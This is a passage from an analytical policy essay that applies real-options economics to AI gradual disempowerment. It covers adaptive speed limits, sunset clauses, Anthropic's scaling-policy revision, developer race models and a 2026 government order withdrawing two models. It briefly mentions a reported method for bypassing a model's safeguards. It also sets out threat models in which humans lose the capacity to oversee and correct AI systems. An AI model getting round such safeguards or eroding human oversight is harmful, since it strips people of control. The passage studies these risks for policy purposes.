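Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives the public a better worst-case result than the cap, where the worst case is taken over everything the firm might be learning and every way the model allows its interests to differ from the public's. The proof compares the cap with direct control of the technology by the regulator. If the firm knows nothing the regulator doesn't, no rule can do better than direct control, so none can guarantee more. The cap guarantees at least that much whatever the firm knows or wants. If the firm goes as far as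 the cap allows, the result is the one the regulator would have chosen. If it stops short because of something only it knows, the public does at least as well on average, because here too the firm is always at least as eager to expand as the public would be with the same information.

This is only a guarantee against the worst case. A regulator that knew exactly what a firm could learn might design something better than the cap for that firm.

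The second main result is about whether the regulator would keep to its own rule. Other rules can offer the same guarantee, for instance by charging the firm less as it approaches the cap. But once development was under way, the regulator would want to drop the discount, because it could lead a firm with bad news to continue. A plain cap has no such discount, and at every stage it is still the level the regulator would choose, so a later regulator with the same aims has no reason to abandon it. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that both offers the guarantee and gives the regulator no reason to abandon it. A regulator that had imposed a fixed ten-year ban would want to lift it as soon as good news arrived.

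The proofs depend on strong assumptions. They assume that the technology is either good or bad for society, and that more of it always makes that effect larger. They also assume that its scale can never fall, that the firm knows at least as much as the regulator, and that the firm's profits follow the public's gains and losses in a way that makes it more willing to take risks. Finally, the regulator must be able to observe the scale and enforce the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them, and how to monitor and enforce them.

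Some of these assumptions fit the benefit agency badly. A ministry can watch one developer, but thousands of offices and firms decide separately how much to delegate, and no single measure of scale covers them all. They also aren't always too eager. A hospital that gets little of the benefit from a better diagnostic system may adopt it too slowly, and a cap can't correct that. The result about keeping to the rule also applies only to a regulator that wants what the public wants, not to one that gives in to lobbying or has come to depend on the systems it regulates.

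Koh and Sanguanmoo's model can also allow for a harmful technology becoming beneficial over time, as researchers find safeguards or governments build institutions. This happens no faster, and perhaps more slowly, at larger scales. The adaptive speed limit remains the best rule in this version. A slower rollout and preparation therefore support each other, because a year's delay is more useful if somebody uses it to train staff and write rules.

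### Limits that expire

A third possibility is to adopt the measure now with a sunset clause, so that it lapses if the threat doesn't appear. The danger is that a useful one lapses because nobody has noticed the problem.

In the running example, suppose that a warning again appears in 80% of cases if the threat is real and in 10% if it isn't. The society intervenes now, then repeals the measure if it gets no warning. Repeal recovers half of the 10 the society spent, but if the threat is real, the society then suffers the full loss of 100.

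Repeal happens in 76% of cases and recovers 5 each time, which saves an expected 3.8. In 4% of all cases, however, the threat is real but the monitoring has missed it, and repeal adds 90 to the loss. That adds 3.6 to the expected loss, so the sunset clause lowers the expected loss from acting early only from 12 to 11.8.

The small gain from repeal disappears if the monitoring is slightly worse. If it detects less than about 79% of real threats, the society would do better to keep the measure permanently. With the better monitoring from the preparation case, which detects 95% of real threats and gives false alarms in 5% of other cases, the expected cost falls to 9.05, not counting the cost of the monitoring.

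Keeping a limit should also require weaker evidence than adopting it. The society stands to lose 10 by adopting the measure, so it does so only if the probability of the threat is above 11%. By the time of renewal, half of that money is gone whatever the society decides. Repeal would recover only the other 5, so the measure is worth keeping at any probability above about 5.6%. If no warning has come, the probability in the example is about 5.3%, just low enough for repeal. A legislature that required the original standard of proof at every renewal would let too many useful limits lapse.

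Suppose also there is a 10% chance that the ministry cuts the monitoring budget and no checks take place. If the limit still lapses automatically when no warning appears, the expected cost rises to 13.1, which is higher than with no sunset clause. If it lapses only after the agencies have run their drills and found no threat, the expected cost stays at about 11.8. A good clause would therefore make expiry depend on a completed test and set a deadline for that test. The agencies' managers would then have a reason to want the drills.

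Periodic review is a milder option than automatic expiry. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), a paper from George Washington University, recommends adaptive regulation, in which regulators revise their rules as they learn, as the default for emerging technologies. It gives four reasons why these technologies need special treatment: information is scarce at first, the technology keeps changing, the outcomes may include extreme harms or benefits, and people may react to the rules by evading them or campaigning against them.

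The last of these is easy to overlook in a model where the intervention always prevents 90% of the loss. If a law requires a human decision on every benefit claim, an agency can comply by having one official sign 500 drafts a day, and reviewers who counted signatures would find full compliance. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends that regulators plan to cope with harm as well as prevent it when such reactions are likely. The agency could do this by keeping a small group of caseworkers who decide claims by hand all year, whether or not the rest of the office follows the rule.

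### If-then commitments and Anthropic's change of policy

Preparation can also include deciding the response in advance. Winter and Bullock recommend if-then commitments, which are rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs. A parliament might decide today that any agency that fails two drills in a row must return a tenth of its claims to human caseworkers within six months. Having such a rule in place saves time after a warning. The rule may also be easier to agree on in advance, because opponents who think the event will never happen have little to lose by accepting it.

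The best-known example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in September 2023. It set capability thresholds, such as being able to help people make dangerous weapons, and listed the safeguards Anthropic would need before its models crossed them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* summarizes the first version as a commitment to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the system "implicitly" required a temporary pause in training if the company's models advanced faster than its safety procedures.

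Anthropic withdrew that general commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic supports those recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", because the overall danger depends on every developer. It argues that if one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced systems.

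The new policy still commits Anthropic to delaying a highly capable model in some cases. It will delay as needed if it has a clear lead over its competitors and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. Neither commitment covers a close race against a careless competitor, which is when a pause would set the company back most.

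In a separate post about the change, Anthropic (2026) reports that the thresholds were harder to use than it expected. Its models came close to some of them, but the available tests couldn't establish whether the models had crossed them. In biology, the models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic adopted the stricter safeguards anyway in such cases, but its uncertainty made it hard to persuade others to do the same.

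Anthropic credits the policy with leading it to develop better filters against weapons-related requests, and notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. The company had also hoped that crossing a threshold would prompt governments to act, but they mostly didn't. Some of the safeguards for later thresholds may be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

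Critics focused more on the promise than on the thresholds. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises from any AI company worthless.

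Someone at Anthropic replied in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. The author admits that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself. Under the same post on another forum, a commenter pointed to an earlier description of if-then commitments as promises to delay development "if needed". The commenter thought it would be strange if this had meant, without saying so, "unless other groups are not also delaying".

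Anthropic had reserved the right to change its policy, so the change didn't violate the policy's rules for revision. But people value a commitment because they expect it to hold when it becomes hard to keep. If the company can revise it at that point, it is closer to a forecast of what the company will do. In real-options terms, outsiders who had relied on Anthropic to pause held an option that Anthropic could cancel.

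Anthropic has replaced the old trigger in its policy with more disclosure. It will publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. It will also publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public goals rather than "hard commitments". The reports may help others detect a danger earlier, but they do not establish who will act on it. By July 2026, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times.

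A trigger for acting on disempowerment would have to avoid the same problems. Anthropic's thresholds were ambiguous even though they concerned what a single model can do, which researchers can test directly. A rule that took effect "when humans lose meaningful influence" would be too vague to apply, while one that depended on whether an agency could process a week's claims without AI would at least be clear. Putting the commitment into a law that covers every agency or company at once would also be safer, because keeping it wouldn't put any of them at a disadvantage. A legislature can repeal a law too, but only in public and with a majority.

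### The White House accord

The United States has taken some preparatory steps without making them law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an agreement on voluntary safety standards that includes independent audits and a planned ten-member oversight board, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the accord is described as "morally binding" and leaves room for later federal legislation.

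The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force agreed the first ones with the six signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company is to set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year. Companies face no penalty for missing the deadline. *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网, adds that the companies are to publish a roadmap of technical controls for areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity by the same date, and to establish minimum internal controls by the end of January 2027.

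Winter and Bullock's recommendations include audits and plans with set dates. The companies could have both in place within weeks, while legislation might take years. Whether they make a useful warning more likely depends on what the auditors are allowed to examine and who receives their findings. Winter and Bullock warn that voluntary standards are least reliable when complying would cost a company billions, because no group of companies can force a defector to follow them.

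The published dates also concern the safety of the models themselves. Even if an auditor confirmed that a model won't help anyone build a weapon or break into a bank, the benefit agency could install it and let its last caseworkers retire. To prepare for that kind of loss, a government would need to audit the offices that use AI as well as the companies that make it.

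## When rivals move or the decision-maker loses power

The running example has so far treated society as one decision-maker that can still act when a warning comes. For AI, both assumptions are doubtful. Companies and countries compete, so the value of waiting depends, for each of them, on what the others do in the meantime. A government that gets a clear warning may also be unable or unwilling to act on it.

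### Why rivals may deploy too early

Competition can destroy the value of waiting, because a rival may take the prize while a firm waits. Economists call such a contest a pre-emption game. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) applies this kind of game to two rivals, such as the United States and China, each deciding when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people do.

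In the model, V is the value of a safe system, π is the probability that the system is safe, and I is the cost of deploying it. If the system is unsafe, the catastrophe costs each rival C, whichever of them deployed it. The rival that comes second gets a share S of the value. Their expected gains are:

going first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)C − I

going second: SπV − (1 − π)C

The expected cost of a catastrophe, (1 − π)C, is the same in both lines, so it drops out when a rival compares them. If S is less than a half, going first is better once V exceeds

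V* = I/[(1 − 2S)π]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that deployment costs 10, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, the winner takes everything (S = 0), and each rival would lose 100 in a catastrophe. Going first is then better than going second if the system is worth more than 12.5, but going first has a positive expected value only above 37.5. At a value of 30, the rival that goes first expects to lose 6 and the one that goes second expects to lose 20, so each hurries to deploy despite the expected loss. If each would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, the expected losses would be 186 and 200, but the difference would still be 14, so the rivals would have just as much reason to hurry. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", and it widens as the potential catastrophe gets worse.

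This result depends on comparing only going first with going second. The formula leaves out the case in which nobody deploys and neither side gains or loses anything. At a value of 30, both would be better off in that case. A rival that puts the chance of the other deploying at r expects to lose 20r by waiting, so it should go first only if r is above 30%. If the loss from the catastrophe were 1,000, r would have to be above 93%. A worse catastrophe therefore does deter a rival that thinks the other might hold back. The size of the catastrophe stops mattering only if the other is certain to deploy.

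According to Tan, a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AGI would outweigh the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that their model describes the time before a race begins, and that once the race is under way, each side assumes the other will accelerate. As evidence, Tan notes that the race between the US and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of extinction. But the rivals would have done the same if they had thought a catastrophe unlikely.

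The paper also doesn't calculate the value of waiting, which Tan leaves to later research. Its thresholds come from comparing gains at a single moment, so they don't depend on volatility, which drives the value of waiting in the standard models.

### Liability, shared prizes and inspections

Waiting regains its value if going first costs more or coming second loses less. Tan's first proposal is a private liability that only the deploying side bears. In the May 2026 version of the paper, the liability has to equal 2C to delay deployment until it benefits the two rivals together. With the invented numbers, a liability of 2C is 200 and raises the threshold from 12.5 to 62.5. A liability of 100 would raise it to 37.5, which is the break-even value for going first, not counting the liability.

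Nobody could post collateral worth twice the cost of a global catastrophe, as Tan acknowledges, or collect it afterwards. Tan therefore suggests that developers deposit money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. The paper's formula doesn't quite match this design because it applies the liability only if the system proves unsafe. If forfeiture were certain, a deposit of 40 would deter an uncertified launch as effectively as a 20% chance of owing 200.

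Sharing the prize reduces what a rival loses by coming second. In the example, the rivals would wait until the system was worth 62.5 if the loser received 40% of its value. The necessary share approaches half as the potential catastrophe grows. Tan has in mind a windfall clause, an agreement to redistribute extraordinary profits from AI. But a country that had won complete dominance could break its promise to share, and its rival would know this before the race ended.

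Inspections would help as long as they showed that the other side was far from being able to deploy. But if they showed that a rival was about to deploy, a country might rush out an unsafe system of its own. Tan therefore recommends combining inspections with prize-sharing.

A frightening accident wouldn't slow the race in this model, since it would only raise the rivals' estimates of C. It could even speed the race up if each side thinks its own system is safer. Suppose a country thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance. Going first then lowers the expected cost of a catastrophe by 10, which cancels the cost of deployment, so the country would go first even if the system were worth nothing to it. An accident might still help if it persuaded each side that the other would stop too. But a government waiting for a warning before it limits AI shouldn't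 assume that the companies will slow down by themselves when the warning comes.

### Rivals that hold back

Competition doesn't always lead to haste. Weeds (2002), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, modeled two firms that can each pay a sunk cost to start researching the same invention. The value of the patent fluctuates, a firm that has started makes the discovery at a random time, and only the first to succeed gets the patent.

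Starting early gives a firm a chance to win the patent before its rival begins. But it also makes the rival start sooner, because the rival could lose the patent by waiting. Each firm may therefore hold back for fear of setting off a race. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until somebody breaks away near the finish.

The table applies her formulas to an interest rate of 4%, a patent whose value has no trend, and a 10% yearly chance that an active project succeeds. Each figure is the value the patent must reach, as a multiple of the cost of starting.

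| Volatility of the patent's value | A firm with no rival starts at | Two rivals start at |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.8 | 1.6 and 3.5 |
| 40% | 5.2 | 9.0 (both together) |

At the lower volatility, the first firm starts much sooner than it would without a rival, but at the higher volatility both firms can wait longer than a firm with no rival would. A race is still possible in that case if each firm expects the other to start one, but Weeds considers joint delay a more reasonable prediction because it leaves both better off.

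Weeds's result differs from Tan's mainly because the first move is less decisive. In Weeds's model, a firm that starts research first can still lose, and its failure does not harm the other firm, whereas in Tan's model the first deployment ends the contest and a failure ruins everyone. If the yearly chance of success in the table were 20% instead of 10%, joint delay would break down even at 40% volatility. Restraint between AI developers could likewise last for years and then end when one of them seemed close to a decisive system.

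### Competition without a finish line

The winner-takes-all assumption is most plausible for a race to a single system that could improve itself or give one country military dominance. It fits gradual disempowerment poorly. If one benefits agency automates its decisions two years before another, the second agency loses nothing and can buy the same software later, probably for less. In Tan's formula, this means that S, the second mover's share, is high. When that share is 40%, the threshold for going first is five times as high as when the winner takes everything, and at 50% there is no reason to hurry.

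Firms still feel pressure to replace people, but for a different reason. Suppose 1,000 firms can each save 1 by delegating more decisions to AI, and each firm that does so causes harm of 2, spread evenly across all 1,000. A firm that delegates gains 1 and bears only 0.002 of the harm it causes, so every firm delegates, and each saves 1 but suffers harm of 2. As in Tan's race, the harm hardly affects any firm's decision, but here that is because one firm's choice makes so little difference to the total. A rule that covered every firm would help, but sharing a prize wouldn't, because there is no prize to share.

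Waiting still has value for a government facing competition of this kind, but firms keep delegating while it gathers evidence, so a later intervention costs more or prevents less. Competition between countries can also raise the cost of acting early. In the running example, if limiting AI alone cost a country 15 instead of 10 because business moved abroad, acting now would have an expected cost of 17, only 3 less than never acting.

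### The chance that a warning leads to action

Let q be the probability that a government carries out a later intervention after a warning. A perfect warning that the government ignores does no more good than one that never comes. In the running example, whose numbers are illustrative, q therefore affects the expected cost of waiting just as the detection probability did, as long as the later intervention is as cheap and effective as an early one:

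expected cost of waiting = 20 − 16q

This equals 12, the cost of acting now, when q is 0.5. So a government that would fail to act on more than half of perfectly accurate warnings should act now.

If the society spends 1 on better monitoring and legal readiness, and the government also ignores false alarms at the same rate, the expected cost is 21 − 12.44q.

| Chance that the government acts on a warning (q) | Wait for perfect news | Prepare, then wait |
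|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 8.6 |
| 80% | 7.2 | 11 |
| 72% | 8.5 | 12 |
| 50% | 12 | 14.8 |
| 25% | 16 | 17.9 |

Acting now becomes better than preparing once q falls below about 0.72. The margin is smaller than with perfect news because some threats go undetected and the later measure is weaker and more expensive. The probabilities of detection and action also multiply. If monitoring detects 70% of real threats and the government acts on 70% of warnings, society responds to 49% of threats, which is slightly too few to justify waiting even if the later measure works as well as the early one.

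Better monitoring can't make up for a government that won't respond. Money for preparation may therefore do more good if spent on making a response more likely, for instance by passing a rule that takes effect when agencies fail their drills. If such a rule raised q from 60% to 80%, the cost of preparing and then waiting would fall from 13.5 to 11, and waiting would again be better than acting now.

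### How disempowerment could lower that chance

People who lose influence may also lose the means to respond. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* describes how this could happen through budgets. Visible crises attract money and attention, so governments move analysts from long-term work to emergencies, and economists who could forecast slow risks leave because their work keeps getting interrupted. Rebuilding that expertise later would compete with the next crisis for funding. Registers for contesting AI decisions wouldn't solve the problem, because they also need auditors and officials with the standing to object.

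In the paper's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or within 25 to 35 years if governments adopt such safeguards. The model is stylized, and these dates have no value as forecasts. The safeguards also need not fail under this mechanism, since a government that used the extra decade to protect its expert staff might never reach that point. The paper proposes constitutionally protected budgets for prevention and a requirement that people deliberate over certain major decisions, even if this is slower.

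Dependence also makes it harder for a willing government to act. The minister who wanted human caseworkers back kept the software because claimants needed their money that month. If a warning comes late, as it may when influence erodes slowly, more agencies will depend on such software by the time it arrives.

This makes a government's ordinary record a poor guide to q, which should reflect how the government would respond if disempowerment were really under way, since no response is needed otherwise. Suppose a government would act on 90% of warnings if its institutions were sound, but on only 45% if it had already lost much of its capacity. If the second case has a 20% chance, the government would act on 81% of warnings on average, which looks safe. But the relevant figure is 45%, and the expected loss from waiting for perfect news is then 12.8, slightly more than from acting now.

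Even a small yearly risk of losing the power to act can make acting now better than waiting. In the earlier example of a society that reconsiders every year, waiting one more year was only 0.12 better than acting. A yearly chance of about 1.5% of permanently losing the ability to intervene would be enough to reverse that.

### Whether early action is possible

All these comparisons make the strong assumption that the society can act now if it chooses to. A legislature that might ignore a clear warning may be even less willing to pass a limit on weak evidence, and the companies that would lobby against a later limit can lobby against an early one too.

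Suppose advocates of a limit get only one serious attempt to pass it, and if they fail, the society never acts. If they try now and succeed with probability a, the expected loss is 20 − 8a. If they wait for perfect news and then succeed with probability q, it is 20 − 16q. Trying now is better only if a is more than twice q. If advocates see a 30% chance of passing the limit today, they should wait for the news unless the chance of passing it later is below 15%.

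If a failed attempt can be repeated, trying now looks better. With q at 40%, waiting has an expected cost of 13.6, while an attempt now with a 30% chance of success, followed by waiting if it fails, has an expected cost of about 13.1. But if failure reduced q from 40% to 30%, perhaps because legislators considered the matter settled, the expected cost of trying now would rise to 14.2, which is worse than waiting from the start. A low q therefore supports early action only where early action has a much better political chance, as it might while few agencies or companies depend on the systems.

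### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

The American government showed in June 2026 that it can act on AI very quickly. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control order barring all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented and reports that it came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

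By Anthropic's account, the evidence behind the order was thin. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass the model's safeguards. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which the method found a few minor, known software flaws, and it said other public models could find them too. The company complied but objected to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

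Officials acted within hours and on weak grounds, which may be evidence that q is high, but this is only one case. Someone who began by considering every value of q equally likely would, after one warning that led to action, raise their estimate from a half to two thirds, still below the 0.72 needed to justify preparing and then waiting.

The warning may not have been the main reason. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* notes that relations between Anthropic and the government had already broken down because the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspects that this dispute mattered more than fear of the model. If so, the episode shows that the government can act, but it is little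 evidence of whether the government would do so after a warning about a company it liked.

The task was also unusually easy. The government already had the powers it needed, had to send only one letter to one company, and could see immediately whether the company had obeyed. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and many customers could switch to one of them or to a competitor. Nobody had to go back to working without AI, so the episode didn't test how dependent users had become.

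Undoing dependence would be far harder. An order could shut off the benefit agency's software in an evening, but it wouldn't supply caseworkers who know how to decide a claim. If thousands of agencies and firms relied on the same few systems, a government would also hesitate to shut those systems off, because payments and services would stop. It would still have the legal power it had in June 2026 but would be much less likely to use it.

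Governments could still learn from the interruption by asking each agency that used the withdrawn models what it did between 12 June and 1 July, and in particular whether its staff took over any of the work or just changed models. This would take little effort and give governments a first idea of where a longer interruption would cause trouble.

### How companies respond to unsettled policy

A government that keeps its options open gives companies a reason to wait too. In *Providing Certainty*, Choi, Schlom and Zhu (2026) model a government that wants a firm to make an irreversible investment before anyone knows how much it will cost to subsidize. In their example, the investment costs the firm 6 and earns it 1 in each of two periods. Each unit of subsidy will cost the government either 1 or 2, with equal probability.

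The cheapest plan would pay the firm 8 if subsidies turn out to be cheap and nothing if they are expensive. This costs the government 4 on average, and a firm that invests at once breaks even. But the firm can do better by waiting and investing only if it will get the 8, which gives it an expected gain of 1.5. To prevent this, the government has to promise 5 in the cheap case and 3 in the expensive one. The average subsidy is still 4, but the average cost to the government rises to 5.5 because it now pays 3 instead of nothing when subsidies are expensive.

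The same problem could arise with a limit on AI that changes with the evidence. Suppose a ministry wants companies to develop tools that let caseworkers check automated decisions. If it might drop the requirement next year, a company would be wise to wait. The ministry could guarantee to buy the tools for five years, but it would then have to pay even if it learned that the checks were unnecessary. Companies' responses therefore remove some of the option value that a flexible rule seems to give society. Choi and colleagues' example suggests that the ministry can avoid the extra cost if it can tie payment to investing early.

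American policy remained unsettled after the models returned. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* had described it as a series of case-by-case interventions, without clear rules, that created major uncertainty for the industry. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly completed a voluntary framework for advanced models in early August but declined to publish it.

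Companies acted before the rules were set. OpenAI at first released GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted partners, which Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes to pressure from the administration. Stratfor warns that such limits could help Chinese competitors, and a similar fear drives the race in Tan's model. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google began working on a common way to judge the severity of safeguard bypasses. Anthropic also agreed to more testing with the government before release. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, told developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to check users' nationality.

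These companies were preparing for the kind of intervention they had just seen. Their preparations may make another sudden withdrawal less likely or less disruptive, but they give a benefit agency no reason to keep its caseworkers. Even before any limit on delegation became law, an agency would have a reason to keep them if it expected the government to ask how long it could operate without AI.

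## Unknown probabilities and unbounded losses

The running example uses an illustrative 20% probability that disempowerment is under way. Nobody has a well-founded figure to replace it. No society has lost its influence to machines before, so there is no record of how often it happens, and surveys of AI researchers about extinction address a different question.

Breaking the question into steps doesn't help much. Suppose disempowerment requires AI to replace most human work, institutions to stop depending on people, and corrections to fail. If each step has a probability of between 40% and 80% given the ones before it, the probability of all three is between 6% and 51%. Pindyck describes how uncertainties compound similarly in climate policy, where economists are unsure how the climate will respond to emissions, what the warming will cost and what future technology will do about it. He offers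 no easy formula for dealing with this and doubts one exists.

### Break-even probabilities

Analysts can use break-even analysis to calculate how probable the threat would have to be for each choice to be best. In the case where delay makes the intervention more expensive and less effective and the warnings are imperfect, waiting has an expected cost of 2 + 58p and acting now has an expected cost of 10 + 10p, where p is the probability of the threat, so acting now is better when p exceeds about 17%. If the society can also prepare, at a total expected cost of 1.6 + 34.8p, preparing has the lowest expected cost for any p between about 2.5% and 34%.

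That range holds only for the other assumed numbers, which are just as uncertain.

| Changed assumption | Acting now beats unprepared waiting above | Preparing is cheapest between |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 2.5% and 34% |
| The loss is ten times as large | 2.3% | 0.2% and 5.6% |
| Intervening costs twice as much, now or later | 26% | 4% and 50% |
| Preparation achieves half as much | 17% | 4% and 21% |
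| The government acts on only 80% of warnings | 15% | 3% and 23% |

At a probability of 10%, preparing is best in every row except the one with the larger loss, where acting now is best. So two people who agree on the probability may still disagree about when to act because they have different losses in mind.

Gibson and Tang (2025), in *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, consider break-even analysis among other methods for assessing AI rules. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to these rules because the costs and benefits are very uncertain and the harm could be close to existential. They also want a standard measure of regulatory risk, as in environmental policy, and better qualitative reasoning. Their recommendation to err on the side of caution leaves open how far to go. Pindyck raised the same difficulty about climate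 policy when he asked, only half in jest, whether countries should cut their emissions to the level of 1930.

Break-even analysis is most useful when an official estimate covers costs better than benefits. Frontier Economics' *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance*, a study for the British government, estimates regulatory and compliance costs but discusses consumer harm and benefits only qualitatively. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023) puts the net social value of its preferred option at minus £351.1 million. To break even, the rules would need to bring at least that much in benefits missing from the estimate, for example by making a £100 billion loss about 0.35 percentage points less likely. The calculation doesn't establish whether the rules would reduce the risk by that much, but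 it gives critics and supporters a specific figure to debate.

### When no single probability is justified

Economists speak of ambiguity when the evidence doesn't justify any single probability. The idea goes back to Frank Knight, who in 1921 separated risk, where the odds are known, from uncertainty, where they aren't. A common way to model ambiguity is to use a set of probabilities and plan for the worst of them. *A Knightian Irreversible Investment Problem* (Ferrari, Li and Riedel, 2020) does this for a firm making investments it can't undo, and shows that exactly one investment plan is best under that rule.

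Whether ambiguity favours acting or waiting depends on what is unknown. Suppose the society knows only that the probability of the threat lies between 5% and 40%. In the worst case, 40%, acting now costs 14 and preparing costs 15.5, so it should act now. Suppose instead that it is confident that the probability is 20% but knows only that the intervention would cost between 5 and 40. In the worst case, acting now costs 42, never acting costs 20 and preparing costs 16.8, so it should prepare. The unknown could also be how well the monitoring works. If a prepared society detected only half of real threats, preparing would cost 14.7, and acting now would be better because it would cost 12.

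Jianjun Miao and Neng Wang proved a general version of this in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise* (2011). In their model, ambiguity can make a firm invest earlier or later, depending on whether it has more effect on the payoff from investing or on the payoff from waiting. People who favor acting early and people who favor waiting can therefore both appeal to ambiguity, and each side tends to mention only the unknowns that the other side's policy would bring.

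Planning only for the worst case is extreme, because if the society couldn't rule out any probability, it would have to act as if disempowerment were certain. *Optimal Stopping under Model Ambiguity* (2019) uses a milder rule that weighs the worst case against the best. The paper also explains why ambiguity matters more for real options than for financial ones. The asset underlying a real option isn't traded and often can't be fully observed, so the analyst has to rely on belief and ends up with a range of plausible values.

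If the probability is between 5% and 40%, the society must give the worst case a weight of more than about 82% for this milder rule to favour acting now over preparing. A weight of 82% is equivalent to assuming a single probability of 34%, the break-even figure from before. The rule therefore still needs a number, but one that reflects an attitude to the worst case rather than a belief about the world, and legislators may find that no easier to agree on.

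### Weitzman's dismal theorem

All these calculations assume that the loss has a known size. The economist Martin Weitzman questioned such assumptions in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Scientists estimate how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide from limited data, so they can't rule out extreme warming. Weitzman showed that this uncertainty leads to a "fat tail", in which the probability of increasingly extreme outcomes shrinks only slowly. In the standard economic model, the value of a little extra consumption rises without limit as people approach having nothing. If the value of avoiding ruin rises faster than the probability of ruin shrinks, the expected value of protection is infinite, a result Weitzman called the dismal theorem.

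This simplified example leaves out the climate and attitudes to risk. Suppose that, if disempowerment is under way, the loss is 100 with probability 1/2, 200 with probability 1/4, 400 with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 50 to the expected loss, so the total is infinite. Any intervention that prevented a fixed share of the loss would then be worth any finite cost, however unlikely disempowerment was.

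If the probabilities are instead 2/3, 2/9, 2/27 and so on, each a third of the one before rather than half, the expected loss is only 200. The two cases differ mostly in outcomes that nobody has observed. The chance of a loss above 10,000 is about 1 in 130 in the first case and 1 in 2,200 in the second. No evidence about AI could distinguish them, yet the first justifies unlimited spending, while the expected loss in the second is only twice the loss in the running example.

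William Nordhaus replied that the theorem needs special assumptions about the probabilities and people's preferences. A society with such preferences would pay any amount to remove a minuscule chance of having nothing left, and real societies don't behave that way towards asteroids. Pindyck argued in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) that it makes little sense for the value of extra consumption to rise without limit. If that value is limited, the expected benefit of protection is finite, and a thin-tailed distribution can justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. Weitzman didn't recommend spending everything. He accepted that a limit makes the answer finite, but stressed that the answer may depend heavily on where the analyst sets the limit.

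In the simplified example, raising the limit on losses a thousandfold, from about 100,000 to about 100 million, less than doubles the expected loss in the first case, from 600 to 1,100. The limit would matter much more with stronger aversion to ruin. For disempowerment, a limit is reasonable if the most that people can lose is everything they now value. Someone who also counts all future generations will set the limit far higher, and the choice of policy may then depend on that moral judgment.

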